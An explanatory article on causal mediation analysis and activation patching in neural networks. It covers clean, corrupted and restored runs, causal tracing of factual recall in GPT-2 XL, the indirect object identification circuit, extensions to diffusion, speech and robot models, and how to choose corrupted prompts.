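# Causal mediation analysis of neural networks: finding the components behind a behaviour with clean, corrupted and restored runs

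## Neural networks as causal graphs

Causal mediation analysis of neural networks is a family of experiments for finding which internal parts of a trained network carry the effect of an input on an output. The experimenter runs the network on an input that produces some behaviour (the clean run), then on an altered input that removes or changes the behaviour (the corrupted run). The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run with one internal state set back to its value from the clean run (the restored run). If the behaviour returns, that state carries at least part of the input's effect on the output.

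Epidemiologists and statisticians developed causal mediation analysis before it was applied to neural networks. They used it to work out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, and the terms "mediator", "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from them. Most of the work on networks concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

### The transformer as a grid of states

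A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) draws this computation as a grid, with the prompt's tokens along one axis and the network's layers along the other. Each cell holds a hidden state, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, so a prompt of seven tokens fills 84 cells.

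Before the first layer, each token has a starting state h(0), the sum of one vector for the token's identity and another for its position. Every layer l then adds two more vectors to the state at each token:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the layer's attention and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately. In GPT-2, the MLP takes as input the state after attention has added its output. Some later models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, which changes the arrows inside a layer but not the sum.

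Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. At each token, a head computes weights over only that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from them, and writes the result into the state at the current token. One part of the head's parameters determines the weights and another part determines what it writes. Information about a name near the beginning of a prompt can reach the last token only through attention heads.

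Expanding the formula over all L layers gives the final state as h(0) plus every attention and MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each component takes the sum so far as input and adds its own vector to it. Its output therefore reaches the end of the network both unchanged, as one term of the sum, and through its influence on later components.

The prediction comes from the last layer's state at the last token. The model normalises that vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by 3.56, the right answer is about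 35 times as probable.

### Causal graphs, interventions and mediators

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly helps to determine the second. A structural causal model adds, for each node, the function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it. An intervention on a variable Z, written do(Z = z'), replaces Z's function with the constant z'. This removes the arrows into Z, and the variables downstream of Z are recomputed.

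The standard example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a 2001 conference paper that went online in 2013. A drug treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both through its intended action and through aspirin. Aspirin is the mediator. The drug's intended action is the bypass, which here means every route from input to output that avoids the mediator.

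Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the example to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The prompt corresponds to the drug, the prediction to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin, since the input affects it and it in turn affects the output. Researchers don't have to infer the causal graph, because the program that runs the network already lists every variable and function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) make this point in a section title of *The Hydra Effect*, "the compute graph is the causal graph". The claim is about the network as an object of study, and they take no position on whether a network learns a causal model of the world or reasons causally.

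The bypass depends on which mediator the experimenter picks. If the mediator is the hidden state at one token in layer 6, the bypass consists of all routes that cross layer 6 at other tokens. If the mediator is a single attention head, the bypass is much wider, because it also includes the residual stream at the head's own token and the layer's other heads. If the mediator is the hidden states at all tokens in layer 6, there is no bypass. Everything after that layer depends on the input only through those states, so restoring them restores the clean output exactly. This is a useful test of whether an experiment's code works, but it doesn't show where in the layer the behaviour is located.

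### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y be the number that measures the behaviour, for instance the probability of the right answer. Write a for a reference input and a' for the input whose effect is in question. In the drug example a means no treatment and a' means treatment; in the three runs above, a is the corrupted input and a' the clean one. M(a) is the value the mediator takes when the network runs on a. Finally, Y(input, mediator value) is the outcome when the bypass starts from the given input and the mediator has the given value. The definitions are then:

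- Total effect = Y(a', M(a')) − Y(a, M(a)). Everything changes.
- Indirect effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a, M(a)). Only the mediator changes. The patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken on it.
- Direct effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a)). Everything changes except the mediator. The patient takes the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

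Consider a toy model, Y = 2M + B, where M is the mediator and B is the bypass. Suppose M and B both go from 0 to 1 when the input changes from a to a'.

| Bypass starts from | Mediator value from | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a' | a' | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a | a' | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a' | a | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 3, the sum of an indirect effect of 2 and a direct effect of 1. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in a linear system. A transformer is not linear, so they may not add up when the mediator and the bypass interact.

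Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the mediator is held at the value it would have taken by itself under one of the two inputs. For a "controlled" direct effect, the experimenter instead fixes the mediator at one chosen level for everybody, such as two aspirins a day. The two effects can differ. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug helps only in the presence of aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero because aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero. If aspirin is fixed at two a day, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because no setting of the mediator can disable the direct path from input to output.

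For networks, Vig and colleagues use the example prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They express effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and give the neuron the value it has when the prompt contains "man". To measure its direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

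Studies of neural networks do not always report both the direct and indirect effects. Meng and colleagues measured the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative, so their results concern the total and indirect effects.

### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

Y(a, M(a')) sets the bypass as if the patient had gone untreated and the mediator as if the same patient had been treated. Statisticians call such quantities cross-world, and they are hard to measure in medicine. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends one period on the treatment and another off it, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. A trial that also randomises a way of blocking the mediator can separate them, but only if treatment and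 mediator never interact to cause the disease. Pearl notes that the only sure way to learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat that patient, who then no longer belongs in the untreated group.

Computing the same quantity in a network takes two runs. The experimenter first runs the model on a' and saves the mediator's activation, the vector of numbers that the component produces on that input. The second run uses a, but the experimenter replaces the mediator's activation with the saved one. The weights are the same in both runs, and only the saved activation carries over from the first to the second, so the two runs test one unit under two conditions. Vig and colleagues point out that this avoids the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that one person cannot be observed both treated and untreated. The experimenter can therefore compute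 the quantity directly, whereas medical researchers have to infer it under assumptions.

McGrath and colleagues say the two fields face almost opposite difficulties. In a network, researchers know the full causal model, including every parameter, and they can read every variable at once and intervene as often as they like. But there are a huge number of variables, and most have no evident meaning. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) go further in *Causal Abstraction*, saying that in one sense people already have all the low-level causal facts about a network but lack an account at a level they can understand.

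The numbers in a mediation study of a network are exact for the prompts it uses, but they can change with the researcher's choice of the two inputs, the mediator and the output measure. Running the network on one input while setting the mediator to its value from another can also put the network in a combination of states that no ordinary text would produce. The computed value of Y(a, M(a')) is still correct, but it may not be a good guide to how the network behaves without intervention.

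### From epidemiology to language models

Robins and Greenland set out the problem of separating direct and indirect effects in 1992. In 2001, Pearl gave a general definition of the indirect effect that does not require a linear model. He writes that people had previously thought the concept had no operational meaning outside linear systems, because holding variables constant can never isolate an indirect path. Neural networks are nonlinear, so mediation analysis would have been of little use for studying them without such a definition.

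Researchers began to intervene on the internal components of networks shortly before they adopted this framework. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first signs of this work to 2017 and 2018, when some groups forced individual neurons on or off in image generators and others altered the hidden states of language models. They credit Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach in 2020. Vig and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to neurons and attention heads in several sizes of GPT-2, with gender bias as the test case.

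In the same year, Atticus Geiger and co-workers began a parallel line of research on the interchange intervention, which runs a network on one input while fixing chosen variables at the values they would have on another. To test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, a broader goal than scoring components, they made matching swaps in the network and the algorithm and compared the results. In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues prove that mediation analysis is a special case of this scheme, in which the proposed algorithm has just three variables in a row: input, mediator and output.

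Meng and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge in 2022 and gave the three runs the names that many later papers use. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was much smaller than the largest models of the time.

Because several groups arrived at the operation separately, it goes by several names.

| Name | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another; the general term |
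| Interchange intervention | The same operation, defined strictly by Geiger and colleagues for any causal model |
| Causal tracing | The version of Meng and colleagues, with random noise as the corruption |
| Corrupted-with-restoration run | Meng and colleagues' name for the restored run |
| Resample ablation | Patching from a different prompt into an otherwise normal run, as in McGrath and colleagues |

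Geiger and colleagues note that some researchers also use the term "activation patching" for setting an activation to zero or to an average, or for transforming it in some arbitrary way. Path patching is narrower and changes only what one component passes to chosen others.

The names of the effects need even more care, because papers define them differently. The definitions above concern a change of input, while McGrath and colleagues define their effects by a change to a component. Their "total effect" of a layer is the change in the output when they replace that layer's activation and let everything downstream respond. In the terms used here, that is an indirect effect of the input through that layer, with the sign reversed. Signs also vary between papers. Meng and colleagues subtract the unpatched result from the patched one, while Mueller and colleagues do the reverse. A reader should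 therefore check the formulas in two papers before comparing their numbers.

### Two running examples

One of the two prompts that recur in the literature and in the following sections is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which tests factual recall. The model should complete it with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues treat such a fact as a triple of subject (the Space Needle), relation (being in the downtown of) and object (Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must recall the object from its training. Corrupting the subject removes the information that singles out Seattle, and researchers then look for the hidden states that can restore the answer.

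The other is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The prompt itself contains the answer, which can be found by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

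By patching backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit, a set of components said to carry out a behaviour, made up of 26 attention heads. Papers refer to a head by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The heads fall into seven types, listed here roughly in the order in which information passes through them:

- **Previous token heads** copy information about each token to the one after it, so that the word following the first "John" carries a trace of "John".
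- **Duplicate token heads** act at the second "John", look back to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before and where.
- **Induction heads** produce the same signal by another route, using the trace that the previous token heads left on the word after the first "John".
- **S-inhibition heads** (S for the subject, John) pass that signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John".
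- **Name mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) act at the last token, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.
- **Negative name mover heads** (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but push their logits down; Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model against confident mistakes.
- **Backup name mover heads** contribute little in a normal run and take over the copying when an experimenter disables the name movers.

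## The three runs, step by step

A patching experiment scores each mediator in a list, using pairs of inputs and a metric that turns the model's output into one number.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the input pairs and the metric. In each pair, the clean input produces the behaviour and the corrupted input does not. Both should have the same number of tokens, so that every saved activation has a matching place in the other run.
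2. Run the model on the clean input. Record the metric and save the activation of every mediator.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the metric.
4. For each mediator, run the corrupted input again. When the model reaches that mediator, overwrite its activation with the saved clean one, then let all later layers compute freely.
5. Subtract the corrupted run's metric from the restored run's. The difference is the mediator's indirect effect on that prompt.
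6. Average over prompts and plot the averages, usually as a heat map with layers along one axis and tokens or heads along the other.

In pseudocode:

```
for clean, corrupted in input_pairs:
    y_clean, saved = run(clean, save=mediators)
    y_corrupted    = run(corrupted)
    total.append(y_clean - y_corrupted)

    for m in mediators:
        y_restored = run(corrupted, overwrite={m: saved[m]})
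        indirect[m].append(y_restored - y_corrupted)

plot(mean(indirect[m]) for m in mediators)
```

The overwriting usually happens in a hook, a function that the software library calls whenever a chosen component has computed its output. The hook can replace that output with a different value before the model continues.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran this loop over the attention heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. One of their metrics was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. Suppose this difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and restoring one head raises it to −2.1. That head's indirect effect is 1.4,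 a fifth of the total effect of 7.

Zhang and Nanda averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts and flagged every head whose effect was two standard deviations from the mean. With this metric, they found only one of the three name mover heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A sweep over single heads gives a shortlist, and they concluded that recovering the whole circuit also takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

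Each prompt requires one clean run, one corrupted run and one restored run per mediator. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 146 runs, provided each head's output is restored at all tokens together. Residual stream states need one restored run for each layer at each token, so the 14-token sentence above needs 12 × 14 = 168 restored runs.

Random corruption multiplies the number of restored runs by the number of noise draws. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 states, and ten draws of noise require 4,800 restored runs. A thousand such prompts would require 4.8 million. The restored runs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. Each can also start at the restored layer, because everything before it matches the corrupted run.

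### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

To find facts that GPT-2 XL could already recall, Meng and colleagues had the model continue a large set of factual prompts and kept the texts in which it produced the right object before any other capitalised word. They then cut each text just before the object and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. On these prompts, the model assigned the correct next token an average probability of 27.0%.

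"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, for example those of "The Space Needle". The noise comes from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. With ten draws per prompt, the average probability of the right token fell to 8.47%. A restored run should use the same draw as the corrupted run it is compared with, because otherwise the difference between them also reflects the change of noise.

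With o for the right object and an asterisk for the corrupted subject, the two quantities are:

TE = P[o] − P\*[o]

IE = P\*, clean h[o] − P\*[o]

The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the average indirect effects at the most important places.

| What they restored | Token | Layer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
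| MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Highest value there | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Around 32 | About 8 |

The MLP and attention rows come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because one layer's output usually had a negligible effect by itself.

Restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered 47% of the average total effect. This state lies in what Meng and colleagues call the early site, the middle layers at the subject's last token. The late site is in the last layers at the prompt's last token. Strong effects are expected there, because the model computes its prediction from that token's final state, so restoring that state must return the clean output. Strong effects at the early site are more surprising, because the model still has several words to process before it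 makes a prediction.

The best layer varied from fact to fact. When the researchers picked, for each prompt, the most effective state at the subject's last token, the average probability rose to 19.5%, a gain of about 11 percentage points. Some of the extra gain comes from choosing the maximum each time, which favours values that are high by chance.

The token with the decisive state also varied. It was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". In both names, the first word is enough to identify the company. A heat map averaged over 1,000 facts doesn't show such cases.

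When Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects shrank somewhat but still peaked at the subject's last token. This suggests that the token doesn't stand out only because it is the last one with noise on it. They also found an early site where MLPs play a large role in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers had more influence in these models than in GPT-2 XL.

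### The severed graph

Restoring a state in layer 5 gives every later MLP at that token a cleaner input, so their outputs change as well. The measured gain therefore combines what the state already contained with what the later MLPs added in response. To separate the two, Meng and colleagues repeated the restored runs with a modified graph:

1. Save the MLP outputs at the chosen token from the corrupted run.
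2. Restore the clean hidden state at that token in layer l, as before.
3. Hold the MLP outputs at that token at their saved corrupted values.
4. Compare the indirect effect with the one from the ordinary restored run.

The restored state can still affect the output through the residual stream and attention, but it cannot change the outputs of the MLPs at that token.

With the MLPs frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean state from a higher layer already includes the outputs of the middle MLPs, so freezing the remaining ones removes little of its effect, whereas a clean state from a low layer identifies the subject but must still be processed by the middle MLPs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

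The attention version of the test can understate the importance of attention when the subject has several tokens. Restoring only the last token leaves the earlier ones corrupted, so attention at the last token still reads mostly corrupted information. Holding its output at the corrupted value may then change little, even if attention matters a great deal in a normal run.

Later results give practical grounds for this worry. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments on 17 models, with 100 facts that the model answered correctly. The GPT and LLaMA families mostly showed the early MLP site. In models based on Qwen, restoring attention outputs in the first layers also had a large effect. Yet in Qwen2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced the indirect effect by only 8%,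 compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL, the reductions were 31% for attention and 70% for the MLP.

Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to information taking other routes through attention when one layer is blocked. They then set the attention outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. In most of the Qwen models, doing this in the early layers sharply reduced the number of words related to the subject among the top predictions. A small drop in the severed graph is therefore weak evidence that attention is unimportant.

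### What the authors concluded

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose a mechanism for factual recall. MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties of that subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

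The tracing results show only that, when noise hides the subject, the clean state at the subject's last token in layer 15 contains enough information to recover nearly half of the lost probability on average. That information could be the answer, "Seattle", or only the identity of the Space Needle, from which later layers compute the answer. Either would produce the same gain of 8.7 points.

The severed graph helps decide between these possibilities, because it shows that the effect of low-layer states depends on later MLPs at the same token. It does not show that the MLP weights store the fact, since an MLP could instead be turning the subject's name into a form that later attention heads can use. The paper therefore goes on to edit the weights, which is a separate experiment with its own problems of interpretation.

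The size of the MLP peak also depends on the corruption method. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another real subject instead of adding noise, the peak in GPT-2 XL was two to five times lower.

### Checks on the code and the data

A patching program can contain a serious mistake and still produce a plausible heat map. For instance, the hook may write to the wrong token, or act before a component instead of after it. Most of these errors can be found with a few test runs whose correct results are known in advance.

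| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Attach the hooks but overwrite nothing | The corrupted output |
| Overwrite a corrupted activation with its own value | The corrupted output |
| Restore the residual stream at every token in one layer | The clean output |
| Restore the last layer's state at the last token | The clean output |
| Restore one state and inspect all earlier layers | The same activations as in the corrupted run |

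In a left-to-right model, restoring an activation should also leave the activations at all earlier tokens unchanged. The third check applies only to the whole residual stream, because corrupted information can bypass a layer's attention heads.

Rounding can cause small differences. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) sets similar rules for its robot experiments. Patching an activation with itself had to leave the output unchanged, and the model with recording switched off had to reproduce its normal output exactly or within the tolerance of its 16-bit arithmetic.

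The data also need checking, because the total effect must be large enough to divide up. When Meng and colleagues cut the noise to one standard deviation, they could hardly make out the effects of individual states because the clean and corrupted runs had become so similar.

The problem gets worse when researchers report each indirect effect as a fraction of the total effect. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 6% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run. A restored run that gives 7% then counts as a recovery of 200%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average. Recent studies deal with this in different ways:

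- Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, keep a sample only if the model answers correctly in the clean run and wrongly in the corrupted run, and if the right answer is more probable in the clean run.
- *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) requires a sufficient margin between the clean and the noised run.
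- *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how an analyst's presentation affects a model's numerical estimate, limits extreme values to the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Each filter also narrows the result. If a study keeps only facts that the model recalls correctly without noise but not with it, the findings may not apply to facts the model recalls less reliably.

### Facts in diffusion language models

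A masked diffusion language model, unlike GPT-2, starts with an answer of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each mask. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) applied the three runs to two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and to two ordinary language models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same noise and ten-layer windows as Meng and colleagues. For the diffusion models, they added eight mask tokens to the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask in one forward pass.

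All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. In GPT-2, the subject's last token is the first position where the model can have read the full name, which might be enough to explain the early site. A diffusion model is a stronger test than another left-to-right model because every subject token can attend to the whole name. The peak was still at the last subject token.

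The peaks in the diffusion models were lower, though. To check whether these models were just less confident, Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities, leaving out those below 0.1. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and tokens.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring only the early MLP outputs in LLaDA scored 0.917, compared with 0.207 for the late ones. No attention-only condition scored above 0.389. The effect moved from the subject to the mask position only in the last few layers. The same sequence appeared in Dream-7B.

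### Facts in speech

Speech makes the corruption step harder because a recording has no ready-made subject tokens. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a model that turns audio into discrete speech tokens and processes them together with text in a Llama 2 network. They converted Meng and colleagues' prompts to audio with a speech synthesiser, used alignment software to find where the subject was spoken in each recording, and added noise to the matching speech tokens. They analysed 754 prompts, restoring whole layers, MLP outputs and attention outputs.

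With written prompts, SpiritLM showed nearly the same pattern as the text model it was built on, with strong effects around the subject and at the final token. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject in the MLP and attention layers. Training on speech had evidently left the text mechanism intact, but as far as this method can detect, the model used it much less for spoken prompts.

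Modica and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the weak result comes from the model or the experiment, since noise and errors in matching speech to text could have weakened it. A speech recogniser got 19% of the words in the synthetic prompts wrong, though many of the difficult words were proper names. A spoken word can also span several speech tokens, so restoring one may put back less of the subject than restoring a text token.

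In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced facts through Qwen2-Audio, which processes sound in a separate audio encoder before the language model. They added noise to the audio frames of the subject and restored windows of nine layers. On one of their two datasets, the encoder's hidden states had the strongest effects in layers 25 to 31, and the language model's MLPs had the strongest effects in its middle layers. The MLP result resembles the one for GPT-2. Unlike in GPT-2, the first word of the subject mattered most, followed by the last.

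Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model encode facts jointly, but the traces alone do not establish that the encoder encodes facts. All information about a spoken subject must pass through the encoder, so restoring the right states there would bring back the answer even if the encoder only recognised the name.

Chen and colleagues studied how audio-language models use information in a recording rather than facts learned in training. They asked five models about the speaker's gender or emotion, the language spoken, or the animal in a recording, and used silence as the corrupted input. When they restored all text tokens in one layer, recovery in the two Qwen models stayed near zero until about layer 18 and then rose sharply. Recovery rose gradually in the two DeSTA models and earliest in Voxtral.

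Recovery must reach 100% by the last layer because the restored text includes the token from which the model predicts, so the useful information is the depth at which recovery rises. For the same reason, the finding that the last token has the highest recovery is partly a result of the procedure.

Adding a second kind of input can also remove the early site. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares language models with LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model. The language models had both sites, but the LLaVA-style models had only the late one when answering questions about images. The study estimated the effects with gradients, then tested its explanation by patching early MLP outputs from the language model into the LLaVA-style model.

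### Instructions to robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. The three runs work the same way for these models, with the robot's actions or its success rate as the metric. Studies of these models do not test factual recall, so GPT-2's early site does not directly predict their results.

Yin and Zhang studied why such models fail when someone rephrases an instruction. In their experiment on one model, VLA-Adapter, the clean input was a standard command such as "turn on the stove", and the corrupted input was a paraphrase such as "switch the stove on", with the scene unchanged. They restored one mediator, the language model's output just before the last of the 24 blocks that generate the action.

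This removed 96.8% of the difference between the two predicted actions and raised the success rate from 60% to 96%. The other 23 blocks still used the paraphrase, so the last block's language input largely determined the action. As a control, they inserted the feature from an instruction for a different task, and the predicted action shifted towards that task. They also looked for a similar bottleneck in other robot models, but none of the models met all three of their criteria for a general bottleneck.

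In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the activations of the model π0.5 during successful episodes. They then ran the model with an empty prompt instead of the instruction, restoring the recorded activations in every layer of its vision-language part at each time step. The tasks came from three groups in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and each restored result used 50 episodes.

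| Task group | Success with instruction | Empty prompt | Empty prompt, activations restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 6% | 80% | 88% |
| Object | 92% | 22% | 70% | 69% |
| Spatial | 88% | 62% | 78% | 62%, not statistically significant |

The mediator here is very broad because the saved activations contain what the model computed from the camera images as well as from the instruction. The recovery therefore does not isolate language, and it may not even show that the robot regained its goal. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues inserted activations from one task into the action-generating part of π0.5 while it faced a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the path of the task the activations came from. Restored activations can apparently make a robot replay a recorded movement, which will succeed if the objects are in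 the same places.

The same treatment failed on another model, OpenVLA-OFT. With an empty prompt, the model still completed 96% of the object tasks, but inserting activations from normal episodes reduced this to about 15%. A restored run that does far worse than the corrupted run suggests that the inserted states do not fit the rest of the computation, and it provides little evidence about where the model processes the instruction.

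Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, localised the effect of language more finely. They corrupted instructions in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole text, and restored the attention output of single layers in the action-generating part of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Their metric was the model's training loss, the error between its predicted and recorded movements, so a helpful restoration lowers it.

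Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects in both models. In GR00T the important layers were mostly early, with peaks that followed the layers where language enters. In π0.5 they included the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most of these effects with gradients and ran exact restorations on some layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. π0.5's early layers still had strong effects in the exact runs, including some that the gradient estimates had put near zero.

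## Choosing the clean and corrupted inputs

Patching can detect a component only if its activation differs between the clean and corrupted runs. If the two activations are the same, overwriting one with the other changes nothing, however much the model relies on that component. A patching result therefore always concerns a particular difference between two inputs, which the experimenter sets by choosing the prompts.

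### What a pair of prompts can trace

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the principle with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The activations contain several kinds of information at once: the text is in English, it is about the Colosseum, and it states a location. A well-chosen second prompt changes one of these and keeps the rest:

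- "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark. Patching then finds components that identify the landmark or recall where it is.
- "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language. Patching finds where the model represents the language, but it can miss the recall of the fact, which may work the same way in both languages.
- Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" changes the requested attribute. Patching finds the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

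Components that do the same job in the clean and corrupted prompts are easy to overlook, because they will not show up on the heat map even if the model could not answer without them. For example, changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" changes the answer from Germany to America, but any component that recognises political leaders, or that makes the answer a country, does the same job in both prompts.

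The IOI task offers more choices because names occur in three places. The table applies Heimersheim and Nanda's list of corruptions to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean input) | Mary, John … John | Mary | |
| New names, same structure | Alice, Bob … Bob | Alice | The names themselves |
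| Repeat the other name | Mary, John … Mary | John | The right name and its position |
| Exchange the two names throughout | John, Mary … Mary | John | The right name, but not its position |
| Third name instead of the repeated one | Mary, John … Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob … Carol | None | All the name information the task uses |

Two of these corruptions make "John" the right answer. Repeating the other name moves the right answer from the first name in the sentence to the second, while exchanging the names throughout keeps it first. Restoring a head that encodes only "the answer is the first name" would have an effect under the first corruption but not the second, so running both helps to determine what the head represents.

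### Three ways to corrupt a prompt

Gaussian noise, the corruption used in causal tracing, needs only one prompt and a list of tokens to corrupt, so researchers can apply it to thousands of facts without writing a second prompt for each. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had become uncommon, partly because the corruption sometimes fails. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* still used noise of three standard deviations in 2026, as did Park and Jo for diffusion models.

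A token swap replaces the key tokens with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement because either prompt could serve as the clean one. The corrupted prompt's correct answer is also a natural choice of wrong answer for the clean prompt when computing the logit difference. The drawbacks are that every prompt needs a partner of the same length and that the experiment cannot test anything the two prompts have in common.

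Replacing all the names with random ones, as in the last row of the table, is a much stronger corruption. It lowers the average probability of the original correct name to 0.0005. This exposes components that a narrower change would miss, but it does not show what information each one handles.

### Noise and token swaps compared

Zhang and Nanda compared noise and token swaps as ways to corrupt the input. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49%. In the token-swap runs, each prompt served once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. In the noise runs, they added noise to every token of the prompt's subject. They then restored the MLP outputs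 of five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token.

The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with token swaps. This is the two- to fivefold difference mentioned earlier, and it held across window sizes.

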